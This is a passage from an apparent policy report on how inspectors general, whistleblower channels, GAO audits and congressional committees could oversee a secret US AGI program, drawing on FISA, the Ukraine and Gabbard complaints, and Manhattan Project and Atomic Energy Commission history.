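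Horowitz's staff read more than a million records and interviewed more than 100 people. His public report of December 9, 2019 identified 17 significant errors and omissions. He also found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open its investigation. Neither party's memo had reached both conclusions. He discovered that an FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's past relationship with the CIA, and the lawyer later pleaded guilty.

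In July 2018 the Justice Department privately told the court about some omissions but insisted that the applications were still sound. The department quickly changed its position once the report was published. The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective steps that day, the court publicly rebuked the FBI eight days later, and the department soon conceded that two of the four applications had lacked a valid basis.

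To check whether the Page case was unusual, Horowitz's staff then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the file of supporting documents its rules required for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department judged almost all the errors too minor to matter to the court. Horowitz replied in 2021 that the FBI should not tolerate such frequent failures, whatever their effect in each case. Congress and the court had received regular accounts of this surveillance for decades without learning how often FBI agents broke the bureau's accuracy rules.

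### How an "urgent concern" reaches Congress

An IG often depends on an employee who notices something wrong. Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 so that people with classified information could report to Congress without leaking it. The act covers "urgent concerns", which include a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, and retaliation for reporting either. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify.

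The process under section 3033 has several steps:

1. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency who intends to tell Congress gives the complaint to the IG. FBI employees can also go to the Justice Department's IG, and NSA employees to the Pentagon's.
2. The IG has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the IG sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments. The whole process should take no more than 21 days.
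4. If the IG does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first notify the director through the IG and then follow the director's instructions on security. The law sets no deadline for those instructions.

The IG must tell the employee about each step within three days. Employees can also tell committee members that they have filed a complaint, and when, without describing it. Courts cannot review what the IG or the director did under the procedure.

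Few complaints reach Congress. Fox said his office received 52 in the past five fiscal years. It sent Congress none of the seven it received between October 2025 and March 2026. Fox decided that three were not urgent concerns, two came from people the law did not cover, one employee withdrew, and one case was still open. More evidence on one of the three arrived after the 14 days had passed, and Fox may investigate that complaint in other ways. He told the House committee that he had to rule on another complaint, from January 2026, by the deadline without being confident that he had the necessary evidence. The IG of the agency involved had told his staff that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier.

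The process would leave out many people who might build AGI. One of the two ineligible complainants worked for a company that did not count as an intelligence contractor. Researchers at an Energy Department laboratory or a Pentagon research office could also be ineligible, unless their project belonged to an intelligence agency. They could still go to their own department's IG, but without the 21-day path to the intelligence committees. A researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to train further might also be told that this was a difference of opinion about policy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a dissent channel that would have to resolve technical staff's safety objections, with a representative to speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous.

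### The Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, a CIA officer filed a complaint about a telephone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's IG, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it.

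Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the president's call did not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity", so the director did not have to send the complaint to the committees. More than 60 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers.

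On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, issued a subpoena and announced it publicly. Newspapers soon reported that the complaint concerned Trump and Ukraine. The White House released a record of the call on September 25 and let the committees see the complaint that day, 44 days after the officer filed it. The public could read it the next morning. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

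The procedure gave Congress its first warning through Atkinson's letter, without which committee members would not have known what to demand. The administration missed the legal deadline for sending Congress the complaint and handed it over only after public pressure. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

Congress closed part of the gap in 2022 by giving IGs sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so the Justice Department could no longer overrule an IG as it had overruled Atkinson. Congress also widened the definition beyond activities under the director's authority.

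### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next major dispute was over the security instructions for which the law sets no deadline. In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Gabbard has denied wrongdoing.

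Tamara Johnson, the acting IG, decided on June 4 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they appeared credible. The employee asked to contact the committees, and on June 6 Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for the security instructions. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the allegation about the intelligence report did not appear credible. The employee's lawyers wrote in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026) that nobody told their client about the second decision until February 2026, although the law requires notice within three days.

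The IG's staff asked for the instructions at least monthly but did not receive them. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) reported that Fox, who took office in October, was a former aide to Gabbard. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reported that, in a letter to Congress, he blamed the delay on the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of IG. Gabbard said that Charles Newman, then acting general counsel of her office, had never told her the instructions were outstanding.

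Gabbard approved the delivery on January 30, 2026. Fox then hand-delivered the complaint to the Gang of Eight, more than eight months after the employee had completed it. The lawmakers had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. Fox told them that he would not have considered it an urgent concern himself but respected Johnson's decision.

Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the law had required delivery within 21 days (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). The text gives his reading some support, since it says the IG must send the director the complaint after determining whether it appears credible, without clearly limiting this to credible complaints. But Fox's office publishes a flowchart in which only credible complaints go to the director. On that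 reading, the employee could go to Congress only after getting instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint, who had no deadline for giving them.

A separate law for other agencies' IGs lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return a complaint so that someone else can forward it. Section 3033 had no such provision as of December 2022. Even where such a provision applies, the agency head decides whether a conflict exists.

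The two sides also disagree about who made the complaint so hard to handle. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, Gabbard said the employee had put highly sensitive intelligence into it, so the IG had to keep it in a safe. The employee's lawyers replied that the original complaint was one page with no compartmented information, and that the IG's investigators had asked for the rest. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern case. That sensitivity would explain careful handling, but not why Gabbard's office could not issue instructions for eight months.

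The Gang of Eight then divided by party. The Republican chairmen, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, dismissed the complaint as politically motivated. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said they could not judge it because officials had blacked out much of the text. When members asked for the intelligence report itself, Gabbard's office said executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential, prevented it from providing the report. In a letter of February 24, Warner and Himes called that claim unprecedented and noted that the employee still had no instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard has since left office.

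Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* argues that newspaper articles forced the IG to deliver the complaint. The Wall Street Journal broke the story within days of the delivery, but Gabbard's approval and Fox's letter came at nearly the same time, so the dates alone can't prove the cause. Public knowledge certainly changed what happened afterwards, because lawmakers could openly demand the report and the instructions. In a secret AGI program, an employee's complaint might be too sensitive for anyone to mention in public.

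### Whether inspectors general are independent

An IG works for the agency head but serves at the president's pleasure, and only the president can remove a Senate-confirmed IG. Ronald Reagan fired every IG he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some. Congress eventually responded by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice before a removal, and in 2022 it also required detailed reasons for each case.

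On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired at least 15 IGs without giving the required notice. Government Executive (2026) puts the number at 17, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research group critical of the firings, counts 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed IGs. They included the IGs of the Defense Department (Robert Storch; Shane, 2025), the State Department and the Energy Department, two of which could house an AGI program. Two weeks later Trump also fired the foreign aid agency's IG, after that office had published a critical report, according to the center's *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

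Storch and seven others sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the firings had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because the president could give Congress 30 days' notice and fire them again. The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to object but does not protect an IG's job, including that of an IG investigating a secret AGI program.

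The White House budget office also refused to release the 2026 funding of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains IG staff, investigates complaints against IGs and runs Oversight.gov, where the public can read IG reports. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* describes how the council could not operate without the money. The budget office released part of it in November 2025, after senior Republican senators Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley objected.

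Hegseth announced changes to the Pentagon's complaint system in the same period, including limits on anonymous complaints. Lawmakers of both parties feared that such moves would discourage people from reporting wrongdoing (Newhouse 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). By July 2026 the average IG office at a Cabinet department had shrunk 19 percent since the end of 2024, and IGs were publishing fewer reports (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*).

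Most of the replacements the Senate has confirmed had worked in one of Trump's administrations. This doesn't prove they will be lenient, and Fox's testimony against the agencies was unusually blunt. Government Executive also noted that the president's most recent nominees are more typical, with experience in IG offices. But a new IG who used to work for the official under investigation faces doubts that a career auditor would not.

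The most important known gap is at the Justice Department, whose IG also oversees the FBI. Horowitz left in mid-2025. Trump made Don Berthiaume, a career IG employee, the acting IG in October, but a legal limit on acting service forced him to step down in January 2026. Trump has since nominated him for the permanent job. On June 23, 2026, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2026) listed the IG and deputy IG posts as vacant, with an assistant IG, Sean O'Neill, performing the IG's duties. O'Neill has the same legal access to records as a confirmed IG, but he lacks Senate confirmation and can't expect to stay long enough to finish a long classified inquiry.

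## Audits by the Government Accountability Office

A president can fire an inspector general but not the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), because GAO works for Congress. The comptroller general serves one 15-year term, which Congress can cut short only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause such as neglect of duty. Congress created the office in 1921 to check how federal agencies spent public money. Its auditors now also examine whether programs work and publish most of what they find.

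### Requests, records and refusals

Committees request most GAO audits, and Congress orders others by law. GAO gives priority to party leaders and to the chairs and ranking minority members of committees, so it rarely has staff for other members' requests. The comptroller general can also begin an audit without a request. But if the Pentagon described a waived special access program to only a dozen committee leaders, GAO would probably learn of it only if one of them asked for an audit.

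David Walker, then the comptroller general, told a Senate subcommittee in *Intelligence Reform* (2008) that federal agencies must give GAO information about their activities and finances, and that GAO can sue an agency that refuses. The comptroller general first writes to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond. The comptroller general can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and GAO may sue 20 days after that report.

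GAO cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. If a president designated an AGI program this way, GAO would keep its legal right to the program's records but could not ask a judge to enforce it.

Even without that exception, suing is difficult. In 2001 two senior House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Cheney's energy task force had met while drafting the administration's energy policy. Cheney refused to provide the records. In February 2002 Walker sued him, the first time a comptroller general had taken an executive official to court for records. That December Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*. He relied on *Raines v. Byrd*, the Supreme Court decision that limits lawsuits by individual legislators, and held that Walker had suffered no injury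 of his own. Bates also noted that neither chamber nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit.

Walker did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law that expressly authorizes the comptroller general to sue for agency records. That authorization may not be enough, because the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury comes from the Constitution, and the law left the intelligence exception in place. When an agency refuses to cooperate, GAO in practice depends on the committee that requested the audit to hold hearings, issue subpoenas or withhold money.

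GAO can also examine and subpoena company records related to most large federal contracts that agencies negotiate. This would matter if the government built AGI through contracts with AI companies. Defense Daily reported that in November 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. If officials applied that order to GAO's requests, the White House would learn what the auditors were looking for before they received it. A company that built AGI with its own money and no federal contract would have no obligation to GAO, though GAO could still audit any help that agencies gave the company.

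### The intelligence agencies' refusal

GAO has rarely audited the intelligence agencies. *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes a GAO official who testified in 2001 that the office had stopped actively auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency wasn't giving it enough access.

In 1988 the Justice Department gave the refusal a legal basis. GAO was examining whether American foreign policy decisions took adequate account of information about crimes by high-level foreign officials, and the National Security Council asked the department whether agencies had to cooperate. The department's lawyers said they did not, for two reasons. They argued that GAO may evaluate programs that the government carries out under existing law, while this inquiry concerned the president's constitutional responsibility for foreign policy. They also argued that Congress,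 by requiring agencies to inform the intelligence committees, meant those committees to be its only route to confidential intelligence. The second argument was much broader, since it could be used to block almost any GAO audit of an intelligence program.

In 2010 Gene Dodaro, then the acting comptroller general, replied that neither the wording of the reporting law nor its history supported this reading. His interpretation of the text was more convincing, because a duty to inform two committees doesn't by itself prohibit Congress from using its own auditors. The agencies had a stronger practical argument, since Congress created the intelligence committees partly to keep secrets within a small group, and GAO takes requests from many other committees.

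The agencies also applied this position to matters other than espionage. Walker gave two examples. The office of the director of national intelligence declined to comment on a March 2006 GAO report about how agencies shared information on terrorism, saying that the review of intelligence activities was "beyond the GAO's purview". It also refused to give GAO figures on the cost of security at the 2006 Winter Olympics in Turin, although GAO had received such figures for earlier Games.

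In June 2006 GAO announced that it would continue its policy of not doing work directly related to intelligence unless one of the two intelligence committees requested it. GAO said it had the legal authority to do such work but not the cooperation it needed. Walker testified two years later that the committees had generally not requested audits of the CIA or the other intelligence agencies in many years.

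The FBI's refusal shows how an agency can escape audits without changing what it does. GAO had reviewed the bureau's counterterrorism programs before Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies in 2004. Afterwards the government counted the FBI's counterterrorism jobs as part of the intelligence community and paid for most of them through the National Intelligence Program. When GAO proposed a new review in 2009, the FBI declined to cooperate with parts of it. Senator Charles Grassley complained that GAO was "essentially blocked". In its explanation to him, which the Federation of American Scientists published, the FBI cited the intelligence community's "longstanding position" of declining GAO reviews of intelligence activities. By the same reasoning, the government could have kept GAO from auditing an AGI program by funding it through the National Intelligence Program.

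### What the 2010 act changed

Walker supported a 2007 bill that would have confirmed GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies. To protect the agencies' secrets, only the intelligence committees or party leaders could have requested audits of covert action or of intelligence sources and methods. GAO would have had to do these audits in the agencies' buildings and report only to the members who requested them and the officials concerned. The bill did not become law. When the House approved similar language in 2010, the White House budget director threatened a veto, and Congress settled for ordering the director of national intelligence to write a policy on GAO's access.

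James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, issued that policy in 2011 as Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (ODNI, 2011). Under the directive, agencies should generally cooperate with GAO. They may not issue blanket refusals or withhold information solely because the National Intelligence Program funds an activity, so the FBI could no longer refuse GAO on the basis of its funding alone. Agencies must explain any refusal in writing.

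But agencies still decide what GAO sees, and the directive has broad exceptions. Agencies generally do not provide information for audits of "core" activities, which include collecting and analyzing intelligence, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. The directive bars them from providing information about covert action or sources and methods. It also gives GAO no access to certain confidential funds, including money the CIA director can spend without the usual receipts.

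These exceptions would probably cover an AGI system that an agency trained for intelligence work. The CIA's own rule for carrying out the directive also covers "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities", a phrase that could describe almost any AI model the agency built.

Under the CIA rule, GAO does not get the protected information even at an intelligence committee's request. The agency sends it straight to the committee instead, according to McClanahan's *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2022). The committee can read the records, but it loses the help of auditors trained to find problems in them. McClanahan, a lawyer who wants Congress to expand GAO's authority, exaggerates when he concludes that the directive lets GAO investigate "basically nothing", since he also reports that GAO had looked at intelligence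 agencies' facilities and contract management. At a 2014 hearing, GAO reported that the agencies' records of contract staff were too inconsistent to show reliably how many they used or what they cost. But in 2020 Dodaro was still telling Congress that he needed its help to get the agencies to cooperate.

The number of cleared auditors is a smaller obstacle. In March 2008, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 of GAO's 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, and 73 of those had access to compartmented intelligence. McClanahan said in 2022 that more GAO employees had such access than worked for the two intelligence committees. He gave no number, and the 2008 count remains the most detailed public figure. GAO could therefore assign a sizable team to a secret AGI program, but each auditor would need the executive branch's permission to enter its compartments.

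### Auditing secret weapons

The Pentagon's weapons programs also contain many secrets, but GAO audits them routinely. GAO released its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) to the public on July 2, 2026. It covers 104 of the most expensive programs, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

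The headline of that article is wrong. GAO found that the programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable weapon, not that they are running 12 years late. Readers can catch the mistake because GAO published the report. If it had been classified, members of Congress who heard the figure in a briefing might have repeated the error, and no one outside the room could have corrected them.

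GAO found that costs had risen for 46 of the 72 programs it compared, by a total of $122 billion, and fallen for 16, by $47 billion. It also examined a faster procurement process that is supposed to deliver weapons within five years. Seven of the eight current projects it studied in that process, including a hypersonic cruise missile and a sensor for detecting missile launches from space, still depended on immature technology. The Air Force planned to start producing a new radar for its B-52 bombers with "very little development flight testing completed".

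The public also learned that Sentinel, the next land-based nuclear missile, still faced considerable uncertainty over its cost, schedule and design. Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress* (2026) reported that the Air Force was still restructuring the program after a cost overrun so large that the Pentagon had to justify continuing it to Congress. GAO could report these findings without publishing how a missile or sensor works. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation that programs in the fast process start with mature technology or develop the technology separately, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Weapons Acquisition Continues to Face Delays* (2026).

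When a report contains secrets, GAO tries to publish a second version without them, as Government Executive described in 2015. That July, GAO gave Congress a classified report on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. In December it published an edited version, which concluded that the ship's ability to fight and survive an attack was still largely unproven seven years after the Navy received the first of these ships.

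GAO has also published a list of the titles of many restricted reports, so the public can know that an audit exists without being able to read it. However, Free Government Information, a website run by librarians, noted in 2015 that the list omits classified titles and reports about only one intelligence agency. An audit of an AGI program at the National Security Agency would therefore not be on the list. A program that the Pentagon did not acknowledge could hardly appear in the public weapons assessment either.

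In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public reports of its independent testing office and cutting the office to save money. GAO doesn't test weapons itself, so it depends heavily on tests that others have run. With fewer independent tests, its auditors would have less evidence with which to check a program's claims.

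### The vacancy at the top

GAO has not had a permanent head since Dodaro's term ended in late December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a GAO official, has led it since then and has all the powers of the office until the Senate confirms a successor. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House budget office, for the post. The budget office's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

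At Ueland's hearing on November 19, 2026, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits. Ueland said he would not be a White House "lackey", according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. A commission of congressional leaders and committee members normally sends the president at least three names for the post. This time Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that considers the nomination, asked that names be sent to him instead. Dodaro and Walker objected that this broke with the law and practice since 1980.

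Paul's committee approved Ueland on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, with every Democrat opposed. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes a letter from 540 former GAO employees, who warned that if one party considers the office's leader partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reports that as of that day Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was keeping Ueland out of the Senate's planned group vote on other nominees.

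Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Republicans have little time left to confirm him. If they do, he would serve until about the end of 2041. He would decide whether to start audits nobody requested and whether to sue an agency that withheld records. The job protections that would let a comptroller general resist a president would also make a compliant one hard to remove.

### What GAO could learn about an AGI program

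GAO has some experience auditing AI. In 2021 it published a framework for auditors that covers how an agency governs an AI system, what data it uses, how well the system performs and how the agency monitors it afterwards. Its later reports on the Pentagon dealt mostly with management. GAO found in June 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and in December 2023 that it had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. Both reports predate the most capable current systems.

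If a committee asked GAO to audit a secret AGI program that cost $10 billion a year, and the program gave the auditors full access, they could compare its bills with the chips it had received and the electricity it had used. They could also find out whether officials had awarded contracts fairly, whether the program had missed its deadlines and whether money had gone to work Congress had not approved. GAO has done this kind of work for decades, and few committee staffs could match it.

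The auditors could also check which safety tests the program required before it trained a larger model, whether staff had run them, and who had approved any exceptions. They could count the people assigned to safety work and see whether the number had fallen. GAO's 2026 weapons assessment examined staffing at 48 programs, and 37 of them reported cuts in military, civilian or contractor staff.

A program can run every required test and still build a dangerous model if the tests measure the wrong things. Engineers can say fairly precisely what a missile must do, and a flight test shows whether it does. GAO generally regards a weapon technology as mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AGI system would behave safely in situations its developers had not tried, so GAO's auditors would have no comparable standard to apply. Outside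 experts could help GAO examine the model, but they would lack such a test too. The auditors could still report who had judged the model safe, on what evidence, and whether any staff had disagreed.

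## How Congress oversaw the atomic bomb and its successors

The Army's Manhattan Project, the largest secret research program in US history, built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, before inspectors general and permanent intelligence committees existed. Most members of Congress did not know what the money they approved was for. After the war, Congress gave one committee more power over nuclear matters than any cleared overseer has had since. Like the bomb project, a secret AGI program would be an expensive race against a foreign rival to build something few legislators understand.

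### How the Army paid for the bomb

The Army first paid for the atomic bomb project with money it already had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in 1962 that most of this money came from two broad accounts, one for the Army's engineers and one called "Expediting Production". By early 1944 he needed new appropriations, so someone in Congress had to know what they were for.

In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to see three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. He brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry 2010) reprints General Leslie Groves's account of the meeting. Stimson went over the spending so far, the money still needed and the schedule.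 Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science and what the weapon could do. The three congressmen approved "without reservation" and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

The same officials briefed four senators on the project: the two party leaders and the chairman and senior Republican of the subcommittee on military spending. In all, they briefed seven legislators from both parties, a group much like today's Gang of Eight.

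Other accounts give different numbers. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* counts eight legislators, while a 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal described four committee chairmen who acted as an informal joint committee. A 1945 memo by Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, fits Pry's version better than Green and Rosenthal's. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* mentions Stimson's talks with the speaker and "leaders", and suggests also bringing in the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees.

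The leaders' main job was to prevent questions. According to Groves, Rayburn learned in advance where the Army would put its requests in the appropriations bill. He, McCormack and Martin then told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the bomb (about $12 billion in today's money) through what Statecraft calls an "innocuous clause".

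The Manhattan Project had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946, or about $33 billion in today's dollars. It had employed 130,000 workers by 1945, according to the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (2018). A program of that size does not have to be secret. The Apollo moon program was public, and Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that it and the Manhattan Project each consumed about 0.4 percent of national output a year.

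### The members who asked questions

Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in military spending, and the huge plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington, was an obvious target. In June 1943 Stimson told him by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. When his committee later pressed to visit the plant, the War Department refused, and Stimson complained in his diary that Truman was an untrustworthy nuisance. Truman still did not know about the bomb when he became vice president, and he learned of it only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, when he had to decide how to use it.

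Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who sat on the House subcommittee that handled the Army's funding, was more persistent. In early 1944 he insisted on seeing the project to check stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of it. By February 1945, with 120,000 people working on the project, members were hearing about it from constituents, and Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

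That month Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more money to the project. In a closed session, he told its members that the project had spent $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel did. On February 24 Patterson and Groves met with Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and some of the country's most capable companies supported it. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

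Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was to debate the subcommittee's report four days later, so he could have raised the matter on the floor. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing, roads and factories as a compromise. Patterson recommended accepting it, since he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

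Patterson also suggested letting two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability," chosen by congressional leaders, tour the main sites. In May 1945 five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, toured Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced enriched uranium. By then the Army had built the plants and was about two months from its first bomb test, so the members could still look for waste, but it was too late to reconsider the project.

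These arrangements kept the project secret and funded, but they gave Congress almost no independent check on it. The seven leaders heard about the bomb from three of its strongest advocates. Bush later explained that Congress had agreed because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. That trust turned out to be well placed, but the leaders had no way to test it. Physicists on the project had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. Groves does not mention the question in his account of the 1944 briefing.

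### Whether Stalin knew more than Congress

Critics of secret AGI often draw a harsher lesson from the Manhattan Project. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, claims that Stalin "was more informed about the Manhattan project than Congress", but gives no source. It also asserts that the project's managers hid it partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), supports the general point that secrecy was meant partly to prevent domestic interference.

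Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the bomb project. In 1941 its spies in Britain obtained the conclusions of a secret British study that had found a uranium bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions, and told him that a test was coming. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, also gave the Soviets information about the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

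Only a small group of Congress's 531 members had any official information about the project's purpose. Stalin therefore knew more than Congress as a body, and his scientists knew far more than the seven leaders about how the bomb worked. But those leaders had heard the project's purpose, cost and schedule directly from Stimson, while Stalin had to piece these together from stolen reports, and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected that some of them were disinformation. The project's managers needed a few members' help to pay for the bomb, so AI Futures Project is wrong to write that they simply succeeded in keeping it secret from Congress.

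Members of Congress could have decided whether the country should build the atomic bomb without knowing its dimensions, but most didn't know it was being built. Keeping them ignorant did little to stop the Soviet spies, who already had authorized access to the project. The Army's own history of the project counted more than 1,500 wartime "leaks", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), though many of these were presumably careless talk.

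### A committee with real power

Most members of Congress learned how the government had built the bomb at the same time as the public. On August 12, 1945, days after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Pry notes that the report also helped Soviet scientists with part of their own program.

Members of Congress and scientists could now argue openly about who should control atomic energy. The War Department wanted a powerful commission with close ties to the military. Representative Andrew May, whose committee handled the department's bill, allowed only one day of public hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* calls this the "final straw" for many scientists. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut held much longer hearings, and Congress passed his bill instead. The law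 gave control of atomic energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission.

The AEC also commissioned the standard history of these events, *The New World* (1962) by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. According to *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, an entry on the research website The President and the Bomb, Hewlett had access to classified files, but AEC officials could change what he wrote.

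The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes powers that the intelligence committees still do not have:

- The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", with no exception for sensitive sources or methods. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and made every other agency supply whatever atomic information the committee requested.
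- All bills that mainly concerned atomic energy went to it. It sent the same bill to both chambers, and if they passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise.
- Some decisions, such as sharing atomic secrets with another country, had to wait before the committee for 30 days so that Congress could block them.
- It employed about 20 people, when the usual limit for a committee was four professional and six clerical staff, and it could borrow experts from the agencies it oversaw.

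Green and Rosenthal found the Joint Committee fairly passive until 1949, after which it began pushing a cautious AEC to expand. From 1951, three of its members also sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic spending. Power Magazine, a trade publication for the electricity industry, calls the Joint Committee "arguably the most powerful in congressional history".

The committee could also punish officials who kept secrets from it. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953, withheld some information, saying he was a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone promised to agree with its view of how to run the agency. Rockefeller had no comparable power over the officials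 who briefed him on the NSA's surveillance in 2003.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Supporters of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy credit it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program, but the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, and his staff lobbied hard for one. Almost all of this argument took place in secret.

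The public learned of the hydrogen bomb project because a committee member, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, said on television on November 1, 1949, that American scientists were working on a bomb far more powerful than the ones dropped on Japan. Newspapers picked up the story, and a brief public debate followed before President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the work would go ahead. Truman was also listening to his secretaries of state and defense, so the committee was only partly responsible for his decision.

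Johnson's remark shows that cleared legislators can leak. It also shows how little the committee did to obtain public consent, since voters had about three months to consider the question only by accident.

### Overseer and promoter

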